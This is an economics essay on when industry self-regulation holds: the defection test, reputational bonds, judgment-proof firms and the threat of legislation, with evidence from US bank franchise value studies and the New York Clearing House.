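# When Industry Self-Regulation Works: What Firms Stand to Lose by Breaking Their Own Rules

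## Why a firm would keep its own rules

Self-regulation means that firms set, monitor or enforce their own rules, alone or through an industry body, with or without the backing of a government regulator. Stock exchanges discipline their brokers, nuclear plant operators inspect one another, and chemical makers sign codes on spills and emissions. The companies that train the most capable AI models publish their own limits on what they will build and release. Governments often welcome self-regulation because firms tend to know their own technology better than officials do and can change rules faster than legislatures can. The long-standing objection is that a firm can drop a rule it wrote itself, or keep the rule on paper and break it in practice.

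Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, defines self-regulation more narrowly, as only what firms provide for the public beyond what the law requires. The wider definition fits the history better, because banks, reactor operators and aircraft makers have all policed themselves partly under legal duties.

In its simplest form, self-regulation is one firm's promise. A carmaker, for example, announces that it will recall any model with a certain fault. Nobody outside the firm monitors the promise, and the firm can withdraw it. An industry body involves other people with an interest in the matter. Its members adopt a common code, and the body may inspect them, publish the results, and fine or expel those who fall short. As Lenox points out, such a body has rather weak powers of enforcement. Antitrust law forbids competitors to act together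 against a member, civil law forbids rougher methods, and a firm that dislikes its punishment can resign. Lobstermen in parts of New England do use rougher methods, cutting the buoys off the traps of a neighbour who overfishes. Government can support either arrangement, with a law that it will pass if the firms fail or with a regulator that supervises the industry body, so that a firm that breaks its own rules risks losing the freedom to set them.

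Managers may keep a promise because they think they should. Lenox expects this to be rare, since shareholders remove managers who give profit away and rivals undersell firms that keep such managers. The owners of a closely held private company, however, can accept lower returns. Outsiders also cannot check whether a manager feels bound by a promise. Economists therefore start by assuming that a firm will break its rule whenever that is profitable, and look for what would make breaking it unprofitable.

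### The defection test

Defection means breaking a rule or promise that one has accepted, openly or in secret, because it pays. A firm that considers it has to weigh a gain now against a possible loss later. Write g for the gain and L for the stake, which is everything of value that the firm would lose if its defection came to light. Let p be the chance that it does come to light, t the number of years until the loss arrives, and r the yearly rate at which the firm discounts future money. The firm keeps its rule if

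g ≤ p × L / (1 + r)^t

The right-hand side is the expected loss in today's money.

Suppose that a manufacturer could save $100 million by skipping a safety test it has promised to run. It puts the chance of detection at one in five. Exposure would cost it $1 billion, three years from now, and it discounts at 10% a year. One fifth of $1 billion is $200 million, and dividing by 1.1 three times over brings that down to $150 million. The saving is smaller, so the manufacturer runs the test. Changing one term at a time, and leaving the others alone, reverses the answer:

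| Case | Expected loss today | Gain | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | $150m | $100m | Complies |
| Loss arrives after 8 years | $93m | $100m | Defects |
| Firm has only $400m to lose | $60m | $100m | Defects |
| Chance of detection is 1 in 10 | $75m | $100m | Defects |

Even when the manufacturer stands to lose ten times what it would gain by breaking its rules, the margin is thin. With everything else at its base value, it breaks them once the loss is more than about seven years away, or once the chance of detection drops below 13%.

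Many safety promises cost money every year, so a firm that breaks one keeps saving until it is caught. If the manufacturer saves $100 million at the start of each year, its savings before exposure come to $274 million in today's money. A $1 billion stake is then no longer enough to deter it; the stake would have to be about $1.8 billion. Slow detection therefore both reduces the loss from breaking a promise and increases the gain.

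The test also assumes that the firm knows the numbers. A manufacturer that believes its chance of detection is 5%, when it is 20%, will break its rules and regret it. A firm with a large stake has good reason to be careful, but some still misjudge the risk.

### Catching few and punishing hard

The product p × L comes from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) proposed that people commit an offence when they expect more utility from it than from spending their time and resources on something else. On this view, different costs and benefits are enough to explain why some people offend and others don't, without assuming that offenders have a special psychology. For someone indifferent to risk, only the product of the chance of conviction and the penalty matters, so halving the chance and doubling the fine leaves deterrence unchanged.

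Becker concluded from this that the cheapest way to deter offenders who do not mind risk is to catch almost none of them and fine those caught enormously. Police and courts are expensive, while a fine only transfers money. Much self-regulation comes close to this policy, with few inspectors and a heavy reliance on the fear of scandal. But the policy works only if the penalty can be made large enough to offset the small chance of being caught, and a firm cannot lose more than it owns.

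Judges have long held that the certainty of detection deters more than the severity of punishment. Becker showed that in his model this is true only of offenders who like risk, and he cited early estimates for seven American felonies that suggested certainty does deter more. That evidence does not carry over to corporate boards, but shareholders in a limited company keep the whole gain from a gamble and lose at most what they put in, which gives them a reason to act as if they liked risk even when they do not. For firms, too, it seems safer to rely on frequent detection than on a ruinous penalty that is rarely imposed.

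### Bonds, posted and reputational

The offenders Becker describes face a state that can fine or imprison them. A firm that breaks its own promise may have broken no law, so its potential loss has to come from another source. The simplest is a posted bond, which is money or property that the firm hands over in advance and forfeits if it breaks the promise.

In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) arrived at the idea by considering corrupt officials. An inspector who can take a $10,000 bribe with a one-in-five chance of detection will take it unless dismissal would cost him at least $50,000. One remedy is to pay inspectors more than they could earn elsewhere, monitor them, and dismiss those caught cheating. Becker and Stigler proposed that the employer recover the cost of the higher wages by charging an entrance fee. The fee serves as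 a bond, which the inspector pays at the start and earns back through his wages if he stays honest long enough.

Firms that deal with one another can do something similar. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, described how trading partners support an exchange with hostages, things of value that one side puts at the other's mercy. He expected to find such commitments mainly where the partners have made specialised investments that they cannot reverse. A buyer that pays for half of a supplier's custom machinery, for example, loses the money if it walks away. But the hostage won't deter the buyer if it can predict that the supplier would rather keep its business than enforce the forfeit. A bond held by someone with no interest in forgiving a breach is therefore a stronger deterrent than a larger bond held by someone who would forgive it.

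Most firms that regulate themselves have posted no bond, but they risk their reputation if they break their own rules. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) worked out when that risk is enough to make a firm keep its promises about quality, in a market where no court enforces those promises and managers don't value honesty for its own sake. They assumed that customers talk to each other without effort or expense, which strongly favours good behaviour because a firm that sells shoddy goods to anybody loses all its future customers for goods whose quality they cannot check before buying.

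The threat of losing future sales does not keep a firm honest in a perfectly competitive market. The price there only just covers the cost of good quality, so an honest firm would give up no profit by losing those sales, while one round of cheating brings a profit. Customers therefore expect the firm to cheat and pay only for the minimum quality they can verify before they buy, and the better product disappears from the market.

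A firm has reason to stay honest if its price is far enough above cost. It then has a continuing extra profit to protect, and it stays honest as long as the present value of that profit exceeds the one-time gain from cheating. In Klein and Leffler's model, this means the profit from a period of cheating must be less than (1 + r)/r times the profit from a period of honesty, where r is the interest rate. The multiple is 21 at an interest rate of 5% and 11 at 10%. They credit the underlying idea to Adam Smith, who observed that goldsmiths earn more than equally skilled workmen because people trust them with precious metals.

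This stream of profit is a reputational bond: future profit that a firm earns only while others trust it, and so forfeits on exposure. A premium that comes in every year without end is worth the yearly amount divided by r. At 10%, a premium of $100 million a year makes a stake of $1 billion, which is the manufacturer's stake in the base case. (Economists who study banks use the related term franchise value, for the present value of all the profits that a firm expects to earn, beyond its costs, by staying in business.)

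Shapiro calculated how big the premium has to be in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), a working paper later published as *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983). Suppose a product costs $100 to make well and $60 to make at the lowest quality the law allows. A firm with a good name could switch to the $60 version, sell it for one period at the full price and shut down, which Shapiro called milking a reputation. To prevent this, the premium must equal the interest rate per period times the $40 saving. At 10%, the premium is $4 and the price is $104. An honest firm then makes $4 a period, which has a present value of $44 including the current period. A firm that milks its reputation makes the same $44, the $104 price less the $60 cost.

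Those figures assume that buyers find out after one period. By Shapiro's formulas, a delay of three periods raises the necessary premium from $4 to about $13. If buyers have only a one-in-five chance of noticing in each period, the premium rises to $20. His examples of things customers find hard to judge even after buying the product include safety features, which is discouraging because most safety promises concern those features.

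The premium survives competition because a newcomer has to sell good products at the price of bad ones until customers trust it, and the later premium repays that early loss. A legal minimum standard makes the premium smaller. If the worst product the law allowed cost $80 to make, milking would save $20 instead of $40, and a premium of $2 would be enough. A government rule can therefore make a private promise to exceed it easier to believe.

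In both models, scattered customers impose the loss by buying elsewhere, but in practice large buyers often impose it. In The Regulatory Review's *Two Cheers for Industry Self-Governance*, Stephen Maurer credits private standards with much of the worldwide fall in dolphin deaths and with changes in how farmers grow food for Europe. He explains both by big customers who insisted that their suppliers comply. Once buyers with a large enough share of the market insist on compliance, a supplier that caters to the others loses money.

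Maurer thinks that self-governance works only where customers are big, suppliers have high fixed costs and supplier margins are thin. Thin margins are compatible with a premium because Klein and Leffler require a price above *salvageable* costs, the ones a firm could recover by selling up. A firm has nothing to lose on equipment it can resell at full value, but a cannery that nobody else wants is worth a great deal while the supermarket keeps ordering and very little afterwards, even if its yearly profit is small.

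### Firms that cannot pay

A firm cannot lose more than it owns, so raising a penalty above that amount does not deter it further. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) takes its title from the lawyers' term for parties that cannot pay in full what a court holds them liable for. For deterrence, a firm is judgment-proof when it owns too little to pay for the harm it might cause. Large companies can be judgment-proof too, because although they have more assets than small ones, they can also cause bigger accidents, and some put their riskiest work into subsidiaries that own very little.

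Shavell showed that limited assets weaken a firm's incentive to take care, and that the legal rule affects how much. Suppose an accident would do $1 billion of harm, and precautions costing $60 million would cut its probability from 20% to 10%. If a firm must pay for any accident, careful or not, the precautions save a rich firm $100 million in expected damages, so it buys them. They save a firm with $400 million in assets only $40 million, so it does not. If a firm must pay only when it has been careless, the poorer firm avoids $80 million in expected damages by taking the precautions, so it takes them. A standard that protects firms from liability when they meet it can therefore motivate firms with less to lose, though not those with too few assets.

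In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan argue for distinguishing firms that escape detection from firms that cannot pay, which lawyers and economists have tended to treat as one problem. In the defection test, escaping detection means a low p and being unable to pay means a capped L, and the remedies differ. A bigger fine makes up for rare detection if the firm can pay it, but has no effect on a firm that already cannot cover the existing one. Better detection still helps in that case. The manufacturer with $400 million to lose would run its safety test if the chance of detection rose from one in five to one in three.

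Legislators can also require firms in a dangerous trade to own a minimum amount of assets or to carry liability insurance. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2004) identifies drawbacks to both. A minimum asset requirement may shut out small firms that ought to operate. Compulsory insurance tends to make firms more careful if the insurer can observe how careful they are, and less careful if it cannot, because the insurer then pays for their accidents without having charged careless firms more.

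### When one firm's failure costs them all

Klein and Leffler had to assume that buyers know which firm sold them what, so that a firm selling a bad product damages only its own reputation. When buyers don't know, they note, the firm that made the bad product loses only part of the business, and the other firms in the trade lose the rest. The industry then has a collective reputation, which all its members share and any one of them can damage.

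A loss shared across an industry does little to stop any one firm from breaking the rules. Suppose the manufacturer is one of ten equal firms, and exposure would cost the industry $1 billion, spread evenly. The manufacturer's share is $100 million, and its expected loss in today's money falls from $150 million to $15 million, so it skips the test. The other nine have the same incentive and may well skip it too, though all ten would be better off if none did. Economists call this free riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving its cost to others.

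Lenox traces the problem to how little outsiders can see of each firm's record. If activists and customers could compare firms' records, they would reward or punish each firm accordingly, and nobody would need an industry code. When they can't, they target large, visible firms, and careful firms get no credit. Industry bodies therefore tend to form where information is worst, which is also where members can most easily break the rules. Firms with the worst records have a particular reason to join because membership gives them cover, and members have a reason to relax once they have it. An industry body can limit both problems if it inspects members and expels violators, but if it does neither, it lends its name to firms it knows little about.

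How far one firm's bad reputation spreads to others is easy to exaggerate, and firms have an interest in exaggerating it. In nineteenth-century Germany, for example, credit cooperatives, which were small, member-owned banks, belonged to rival associations, one mainly urban and one overwhelmingly rural. The urban leaders complained that failures in the countryside hurt their own members, and they campaigned for compulsory audits. An 1889 law required an audit every two years, but each side went on complaining about the other's low standards.

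In *Reputational Externality and Self-Regulation*, a preliminary draft, Evans and Guinnane (2005) built a model to see whether one group of producers can reasonably complain that another's bad work hurts its reputation. Customers in the model never return to the same producer, so no producer can earn a reputation of its own, and each group relies on an auditor. But customers can tell the groups apart. If the two groups' costs of producing good quality are unrelated, customers learn nothing about one group from the other's bad work, and the damage does not spread. It spreads only when the costs are the same, because one group's failure is then evidence of how tempted the other is to cut quality. Evans and Guinnane conclude that shared reputation is a weak argument for forcing everyone under common rules.

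The result assumes that customers reason very well, and frightened people may not draw such distinctions. It is still a useful check on any claim that the firms in an industry share the same fate, which requires that the public either cannot tell the firms apart or believes they all have the same weakness. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American nuclear operators had reason to think that both were true of them. Evans and Guinnane also describe a model by the economist Jean Tirole that shows how hard it is for a group to lose a bad reputation. In the model, employers who cannot distinguish today's workers from their corrupt predecessors will not trust them, so the workers have little to lose by being corrupt.

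### The threat of a law

If an industry fails to police itself, legislators may pass a law to regulate it. Lenox calls this threat the most obvious pressure on firms to self-regulate. When a firm breaks its own rules, its expected loss from this threat is the cost the law would impose on it, multiplied by how much the breach raises the chance that the law passes. That loss is zero if legislators have ruled out a law or are certain to pass one whatever firms do.

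The threat of a law also hangs over the whole industry, so each firm can still free ride on the others' restraint. Suppose that a law would cost each of ten firms $300 million, and that one firm's breach would raise the chance of the law from 20% to 30%. Ignoring delay, the breach has an expected cost of $270 million for the other nine firms but only $30 million for the firm itself. If the firm gains $100 million from the breach, it will go ahead. If the breach instead raised the chance to 90%, the firm's own expected cost would be $210 million and it would hold back. The threat therefore works best on a firm so prominent that its breach alone would get the law passed. Lenox cites work by Segerson and Dawson that explains why some firms sustain an industry programme even while others shirk. Those firms join because membership costs them less than the regulation that would follow if the programme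 collapsed.

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, 2000) models firms that clean up to keep citizens from organising for a law. Organising takes effort, so firms need to clean up only enough to make it not worthwhile. The paper also found that toxic releases in the United States fell where membership of conservation groups, its measure of the threat that citizens would organise, had grown. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (Peter DeMarzo, Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty, 2005) reached a similar result for bodies that police fraud among their own members, as stock exchanges do. Without a threat of government investigation, such a body investigates less often than customers would like. With one, it investigates more, but only enough that government no longer finds it worthwhile to step in.

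Both models imply that an industry threatened with legislation aims to do just enough to prevent it. That may be much less than the danger requires, especially when legislators understand the danger poorly.

An industry body left to itself might ignore cheating, because each time it catches a member it also shows consumers that its members cheat. Nuñez (2016), in *A repeated game of self regulation*, analysed such a body's dealings over time with consumers who cannot fully observe either its vigilance or the fraud it is supposed to stop, and identified five obstacles to its being vigilant. Public regulation in parallel can restore the body's incentive to use its inside knowledge of quality to police its members.

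An existing regulator can give firms something to lose by varying how closely it watches them. Winston Harrington (1988), in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted*, asked why most firms seemed to comply with American environmental rules most of the time, even though agencies inspected seldom and fined lightly. In his model, the regulator mostly leaves one group of firms alone and inspects another often, with heavier penalties. A firm that violates the rules in the lenient group can be moved to the strict one, where it has to comply before it can get out. Some firms then comply to keep or regain light treatment, even though compliance costs more than any single fine. For this to work, the regulator needs the staff and legal power to make strict treatment unpleasant, and a voluntary scheme with no regulator behind it has neither.

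### Six conditions

The formula treats the firm as one person, but whoever makes the decision may not bear the loss. Suppose the head of a division earns a $1 million bonus by saving the $100 million and will have left before the loss arrives in year three. With $1 billion at stake, the company passes the defection test, but the division head has nothing to lose unless the company can claw back the bonus. Shareholders who plan to sell before the news breaks are in a similar position.

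The loss may also depend on something other than the harm the rule was written to prevent. In Klein and Leffler's market, customers punish a firm for poor quality in what they themselves bought. A factory that poisons a river can keep its reputation with distant customers as long as its goods are excellent. A large stake makes a firm careful about whatever would trigger the loss, which can be a missed delivery or an embarrassing headline rather than that harm.

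A firm has a reason to keep its own safety rules when six conditions hold at once. Most of the terms in its expected loss from breaking them multiply, so if one of those terms is near zero, the expected loss is too. For example, a company worth $100 billion has an expected loss of zero if nobody can detect its breaches.

1. The stake is large compared with the gain from defection, and the firm owns enough to lose it.
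2. Somebody outside the firm's control sees the breach.
3. Somebody has the power to impose the loss and will use it, even when forgiveness would be more convenient.
4. The loss comes soon.
5. It falls on the people who make the decision.
6. The event that triggers it is the harm that the public cares about.

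## US banks: less profit to protect, more risk

Economists have measured the first of the six conditions, a large enough stake, most directly in American banking. Some banks would lose much more than others by failing, and a bank's share price gives a rough idea of how much, so researchers can check whether banks with more to lose take fewer risks. The government supervised all of these banks, and none of the studies concerns a code that the industry wrote for itself. The results show how much risk regulated firms choose to take, which bears on self-regulation because a firm deciding whether to keep its own safety rule faces a similar choice.

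### How deposit insurance invites risk

When a company takes big risks, its lenders usually charge it higher interest or ask for their money back. Depositors have no reason to do either if the government guarantees their deposits. This tempts banks to take more risk because somebody else will bear the loss, a problem economists call moral hazard. *Stealing Deposits*, a study of banks in the early twentieth century, found strong evidence that deposit insurance raised risk by removing the discipline that depositors had imposed on uninsured banks.

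Suppose a bank holds $100 million of insured deposits and $4 million of capital from its owners. It can make ordinary loans and keep its capital roughly unchanged, or it can back a property scheme with an even chance of gaining $20 million or losing $30 million. On average, the scheme loses $5 million. But if it fails, the owners lose only their $4 million, and the deposit insurer pays the other $26 million. The owners therefore have an even chance of gaining $20 million or losing $4 million, so they back the scheme.

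Now suppose the same bank also has a franchise value of $25 million. If the bank fails, the owners lose those future profits as well. A losing coin toss now costs them $29 million, so they turn it down. Their stake in the defection test is capital plus franchise value, and in this example they gamble whenever that total is less than $20 million.

Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1996), in *Banks with Something to Lose*, trace franchise value to protection from competitors and to whatever a bank does better than its rivals, such as running its branches cheaply or knowing from long experience which borrowers will repay. They expect franchise value to restrain owners more consistently than capital does, because capital rises and falls with interest rates and the economy, while a bank that operates more cheaply than its rivals can expect profits even in a bad year.

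### Competition and the failures of the 1980s

Federal deposit insurance carried moral hazard from the start, yet it seemed to work well for most of its first fifty years. Serious trouble began only in the early 1980s. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, proposed that competition had reduced the value of a bank's charter (its licence to operate), and that banks with less to protect then chose riskier assets and held less capital.

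American law had long limited competition between banks. Before 1970, about two-thirds of the states restricted banks from opening branches within their borders. A 1956 federal law barred bank holding companies, the firms that own banks, from buying a bank in another state unless that state expressly allowed it, and none did. Federal ceilings on interest rates also limited how much banks could bid against each other for savings.

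Keeley documented a fall in franchise value from the 1950s through the 1970s, as legislators loosened the rules and other financial firms began competing with banks. Money market funds, for example, offered savers a close substitute for a bank deposit, and cash machines let a bank enter a new town without building a full branch. In the 1980s, an average of almost 100 American banks failed each year, the highest rate in fifty years.

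A long decline followed by a wave of failures is weak evidence by itself, because interest rates and property prices also swung sharply in those years. Keeley therefore compared individual companies. A working-paper version, *Deposit insurance, risk, and market power in banking* (1988), describes a sample of 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. He measured their risk by how much capital they held, valued at market prices, and by the interest they paid on large certificates of deposit, whose buyers had reason to demand higher rates from a bank that might fail. By these measures, companies with lower franchise value took more risk.

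### Measuring what a bank has to lose

Demsetz and colleagues extended Keeley's work to 1986 through 1994 and used more measures of risk. They followed more than 100 bank holding companies, which gave them 938 observations, each covering one company for one year. In 1993, each company had between $170 million and $231 billion in assets, and together they held a little less than half of all US banking assets.

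Nobody can observe franchise value directly, so they estimated it from the gap between what investors thought a company was worth and what it would cost to rebuild it:

Q = (market value of shares + book value of debts) / (book value of assets − goodwill)

Goodwill is the amount above book value that a company has paid for businesses it bought. Demsetz and colleagues subtracted it because it is a kind of franchise value. If investors value a company at $520 million and its assets would cost $500 million to replace, Q is 1.04 and franchise value is 4% of assets. Franchise value in the sample averaged 2% of assets, and the highest was 22%.

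The study's main measure of risk was how much a company's weekly share returns varied over a year. If investors keep changing their minds about a bank's future profits, the bank is probably doing something risky. The measure covers all sources of risk, including bad loans, heavy borrowing and bets on derivatives. The study measured franchise value at the start of each year and risk over the months that followed, and it adjusted for the company's size and for income growth in the states where it operated.

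Each additional percentage point of franchise value was associated with about 3.6% less risk. A company with franchise value equal to 5% of its assets therefore ran about 18% less risk than a similar company with none. When Demsetz and colleagues compared each company only with its own record in other years, the figure was 2.9%, so the result does not simply reflect lasting differences between good banks and bad ones.

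The safer companies got there in two ways:

| Measure | Change per extra point of franchise value | Same, comparing each company only with itself |
|---|---|---|
| Overall risk | 3.6% lower | 2.9% lower |
| Capital as a share of assets | 1.2% higher | 0.6% higher |
| Concentration of loans in a few categories | 0.5% lower | 0.5% lower |
| Loans as a share of assets | No clear change | No clear change |
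| Business loans as a share of assets | No clear change | No clear change |

Companies with higher franchise value held more capital and spread their loans more evenly across property, consumer, business and other lending. They did not retreat from lending, or even from the riskier business loans. Demsetz and colleagues suggest that banks find it expensive to change whom they lend to, and that lending relationships are themselves a source of franchise value, which could hide some retreat from lending. More capital does not explain the whole effect, because companies with higher franchise value still ran less risk than others with the same capital.

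As franchise value rose, risks common to all banks fell about as much as risks specific to one company. One might expect the common risks to fall less, since a government is more likely to rescue many failing banks than one.

The effect is small compared with the differences between banks, whose caution also depended on other things. A company whose franchise value was one standard deviation (about three percentage points) above average would have had share returns that varied by roughly 30% a year instead of 33%. Across the sample, this variation ranged from 10% to 181%.

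### Correlation and cause

The figures could also look this way even if franchise value made no bank more careful. Safe banks can borrow more cheaply from uninsured lenders, which raises their profits, so caution may produce franchise value. Good managers may also produce both. Gan (2004) points out in *Banking market structure and financial stability* that share prices tend to swing more after they have fallen. A bank whose shares have fallen will then show low franchise value and high risk, even if its managers have changed nothing. Demsetz and colleagues reduced this problem by measuring franchise value before risk, but the effects of a bad year can carry into the next.

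One known error, by contrast, may make the link look weaker than it is. Deposit insurance is worth more to a risky bank than to a safe one, and investors include that benefit in the share price, so risky banks appear to have more franchise value than they do.

Other researchers have had mixed results. Gan cites two studies in which the link depended on the years chosen, and a third, by Gorton and Rosen, in which the choices of well-capitalised banks did not fit the theory. Gorton and Rosen blame managers, who may take big risks to hide poor prospects from shareholders.

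Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1997), in *Agency Problems and Risk Taking at Banks*, examined managers' role in bank risk using data on 367 bank holding companies from 1991 to 1995. The link between low franchise value and higher risk held after they controlled for who owned the shares. Among companies whose managers owned some of the stock, those with low franchise value took about 50% more risk than those with high franchise value.

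Among banks with low franchise value, those whose managers owned no stock took less risk. Their shareholders had little to lose from a gamble, but the managers could still lose their jobs. Only about 4% of the sample fitted this description, and most of those companies gave their managers shares within a year, after which risk went up. The condition that the loss fall on whoever makes the decision therefore does not always favor paying managers in shares. Doing so makes managers only as careful as the owners, which can increase risk at a bank whose owners have little to lose.

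### Gambling with insured deposits

American savings institutions, called thrifts, took deposits and lent mainly for home mortgages. In the late 1970s and early 1980s they lost both parts of their stake. Rising interest rates reduced the value of their old fixed-rate mortgages, which used up their capital. Money market funds competed for their savers, and a growing market in mortgage securities cut the profit on home loans. Thrift owners had little reason to put in new money, and many used insured deposits to buy junk bonds and commercial property. If the bets succeeded, the thrifts would be solvent again, and if they failed, the insurance fund would pay. A great many of the bets failed, and taxpayers bailed out the fund.

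Gan studied this behaviour in Texas, where thrifts were hit by a shock from outside the industry. Oil prices collapsed in 1986, and a federal tax law passed that year made property a less attractive investment. House prices in Houston were more than 30% lower at the end of 1987 than in 1984. The crash wiped out the thrifts' current profits, so they had mainly their prospects left to lose. In theory, a thrift with good prospects should become as safe as it can in order to survive, while one with poor prospects should gamble.

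To see which thrifts were gambling, Gan looked at two choices that managers made knowingly. The first was direct investment in property. A thrift might put a token $1,000 into a partnership with a developer and then finance the project with risky loans, so a small holding could indicate a much larger bet. The second was the use of brokered deposits, which brokers collected from savers across the country and placed with whoever paid well. Between 1984 and 1987, direct property investment at Texas thrifts rose from 1.0% to 2.3% of assets, and brokered deposits rose from 4.0% to 7.7%. Both shares changed little at thrifts elsewhere in the country.

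After the crash, urban thrifts with lower predicted franchise value were more likely to increase their risk, while those with higher values tended to reduce it. Few Texas thrifts had publicly traded shares, so Gan used profitability before the crash as a guide to franchise value and predicted that profitability partly from the number of thrifts in the same town. More local rivals meant lower profitability. The difference in risk-taking was clearer for property investment than for brokered deposits. It did not appear among rural thrifts, which the crash seems to have largely spared.

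This is better evidence of cause than a plain correlation, because thrift owners did not cause the fall in oil prices. Gan also found that the link between franchise value and risk grew stronger during the crisis. Testing for a change in the link cancels out any error that stays constant over time, but the statistical support was moderate and depended in part on controlling for how heavily each thrift had borrowed. Gan could not establish a link between the levels of franchise value and risk over the whole period.

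Franchise value did not predict which thrifts failed either. Gan attributes this to regulators letting many failing thrifts stay open. Supervision was weak in other ways too, so owners with almost nothing to lose were also unlikely to be caught. When the regional regulator moved its headquarters to Dallas in 1983, a quarter of its staff did not go, and according to one study Gan cites, most thrifts went without any examination between 1983 and 1985.

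### Competition among credit rating agencies

Competition may have a similar effect in a business without deposit insurance. Credit rating agencies grade companies' bonds by the risk of default, and the companies pay for the grades, so an agency's honesty depends heavily on its wish to protect its reputation. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied what happened to Moody's and Standard & Poor's as a third agency, Fitch, grew from under a tenth of corporate bond ratings in the typical industry in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Where Fitch had gained more ground, the two older agencies gave higher and less informative ratings. In industries where Fitch's share was low, companies that Standard & Poor's rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as sound, compared with 2.2 times where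 Fitch's share was high. Becker and Milbourn think the most likely reason is that the older agencies expected less future profit from a good reputation, as Klein and Leffler's theory predicts. They warn against generalising, since bond ratings can take years to prove wrong, and they cite research in which competition improved the work of share analysts. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined the effect of Fitch's share, weighing this explanation against the view that agencies do not inflate ratings at the expense of their reputation.

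### Profits that finance bigger gambles

Some of the institutions that lost the most in the 2008 financial crisis had been very profitable. The Swiss bank UBS earned over 30% a year on the capital allocated to its wealth management business, but in 2008 it lost more than $50 billion on investments it had built up in about two years. Washington Mutual had a profitable business with consumers and small firms but lost $22 billion on risky mortgages. The insurer AIG, one of three American companies with the top credit rating, lost over $100 billion.

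Martynova, Ratnovski and Vlahu (2019), in *Bank profitability, leverage constraints, and risk-taking*, offer an explanation. In their model, a bank has a steady core business that it cannot easily expand and a side business that it can, such as trading securities. Lenders allow a bank with a more profitable core to borrow more, so it can run the side business on a larger scale, which makes a risky strategy there more rewarding. Earlier theories treated the size of a bank's investments as fixed, so the bank chose only how risky to make them.

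The bank with $29 million to lose refused a scheme that might gain $20 million or lose $30 million. If its steady profits persuade lenders to fund a scheme twice the size, it might gain $40 million or lose $60 million. The owners can still lose only their $29 million, so they accept. New lenders may agree because they hold collateral and are repaid first, which leaves the loss to deposit insurers and earlier lenders. In the model, profitable banks are more likely to gamble when this kind of lending is available and when limits on borrowing are loose, as they were in many rich countries before 2008.

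Martynova and colleagues present a theory and three striking examples, but they don't measure how often this happens. They accept that the fear of losing franchise value restrains banks. In their model, it can still do so in the core business while the same bank takes large risks elsewhere. If a firm's stake also determines how large a gamble it can take, the size of that stake is an incomplete guide to the firm's caution.

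### When depositors run

Franchise value may also disappear just when it is most needed. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank, the sixteenth largest in the United States, collapsed. During the pandemic, when interest rates were low, it had invested a surge of deposits in long-term bonds, which lost value when rates rose. Many other banks had similar losses. The San Francisco Fed's *Bank Franchise as a Stabilizing Force* (2024) cites an estimate that American banks had $1.75 trillion of unrealised losses on their loans and securities.

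The same rise in rates made deposits more valuable to the banks, which could pay savers less than the market rate. The paper that estimated the banks' losses values this advantage at about $1.7 trillion, almost enough to offset them. But a bank keeps the advantage only while depositors stay. Much of Silicon Valley Bank's money came from depositors with balances above the insurance limit, and when they realised they might lose it, they rushed to withdraw it.

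Owners who expect a run on their bank therefore have less to lose than its normal profits suggest, so their reason for caution weakens as the danger grows. Most American banks survived in 2023, but the Federal Reserve set up a special lending programme and the authorities protected uninsured depositors, so we cannot tell from the episode how well franchise value alone would have steadied the banks.

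## The New York Clearing House: collateral, inspection and expulsion

From 1836 until the Federal Reserve opened in 1914, the United States had no central bank to lend to banks facing a run. Banks in New York instead lent to one another through the New York Clearing House Association. No law required it, but members inspected one another's books and could expel a bank that broke the rules. Yue and Ingram, in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, present the association as proof that an industry can protect a shared reputation by controlling how its members behave. Yue, Luo and Ingram (2013), in *The Failure of Private Regulation*, explain why the association's self-regulation later broke down.

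### Why banks wanted to belong

Fifty-two banks founded the association in 1853 to save labour. Without a clearing house, a bank had to send a clerk to each of the other banks to collect the money for cheques its customers had deposited. Members of the association met every day at a fixed hour, exchanged their cheques and paid only the differences. A bank that brought in $500,000 of cheques and owed $520,000 on those brought by others would pay $20,000. In 1911, members exchanged $92 billion of cheques and needed money for only 4.7% of that sum, according to the House of Representatives' *Report of the Committee Appointed Pursuant to House Resolutions 429 and 504* (1913). The committee was investigating the power of Wall Street and was highly critical of it, but still thought that no large deposit bank could manage without the service.

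Members also shared the risk of bank runs. Ordinary depositors could not judge whether a bank was sound, so when one bank got into trouble they suspected the others and rushed to withdraw their money. A sound bank then had to sell its assets quickly, often at a steep discount, which could make it insolvent. Because of the limits on branches, a New York bank could not fall back on business elsewhere. The banks therefore had a collective reputation in the strict sense, and even a careful bank had good reason to care how the others behaved.

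### Admission, reserves and inspection

A bank that wanted to join the association had to submit to an examination, have a minimum amount of capital and win the votes of three-quarters of the members. After joining, it needed the association's consent to change its owners, managers or charter.

Members had to keep large cash reserves and report their condition every week. The association could also audit a member's books at any time, such as after hearing a rumour about the member. It later hired a chief examiner with a staff of twelve, when the federal Comptroller of the Currency had two people examining national banks in the city. The Comptroller admitted to the House committee that federal examinations were superficial.

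The association was small, with 50 to 60 members during most of its time as a regulator, and nearly all did business in Manhattan. They were well placed to spot trouble because they lent in the same market and knew what each other's assets were worth. In the defection test, all this raised p, the chance that a breach would be discovered.

### Loans in a panic

In its early years, the association dealt with panics by pooling its members' cash reserves. The pool was unpopular, because careful banks got nothing for contributing to it and reckless ones could go on taking risks at the others' expense. From the 1870s, the association relied instead on loan certificates, which worked as follows:

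1. A member that was short of cash took securities, or loans it had made to customers, to a committee of bankers.
2. The committee held them as collateral and gave the bank certificates for a smaller amount.
3. The bank used the certificates to pay what it owed other members at the daily clearing, which left it more cash for its depositors.
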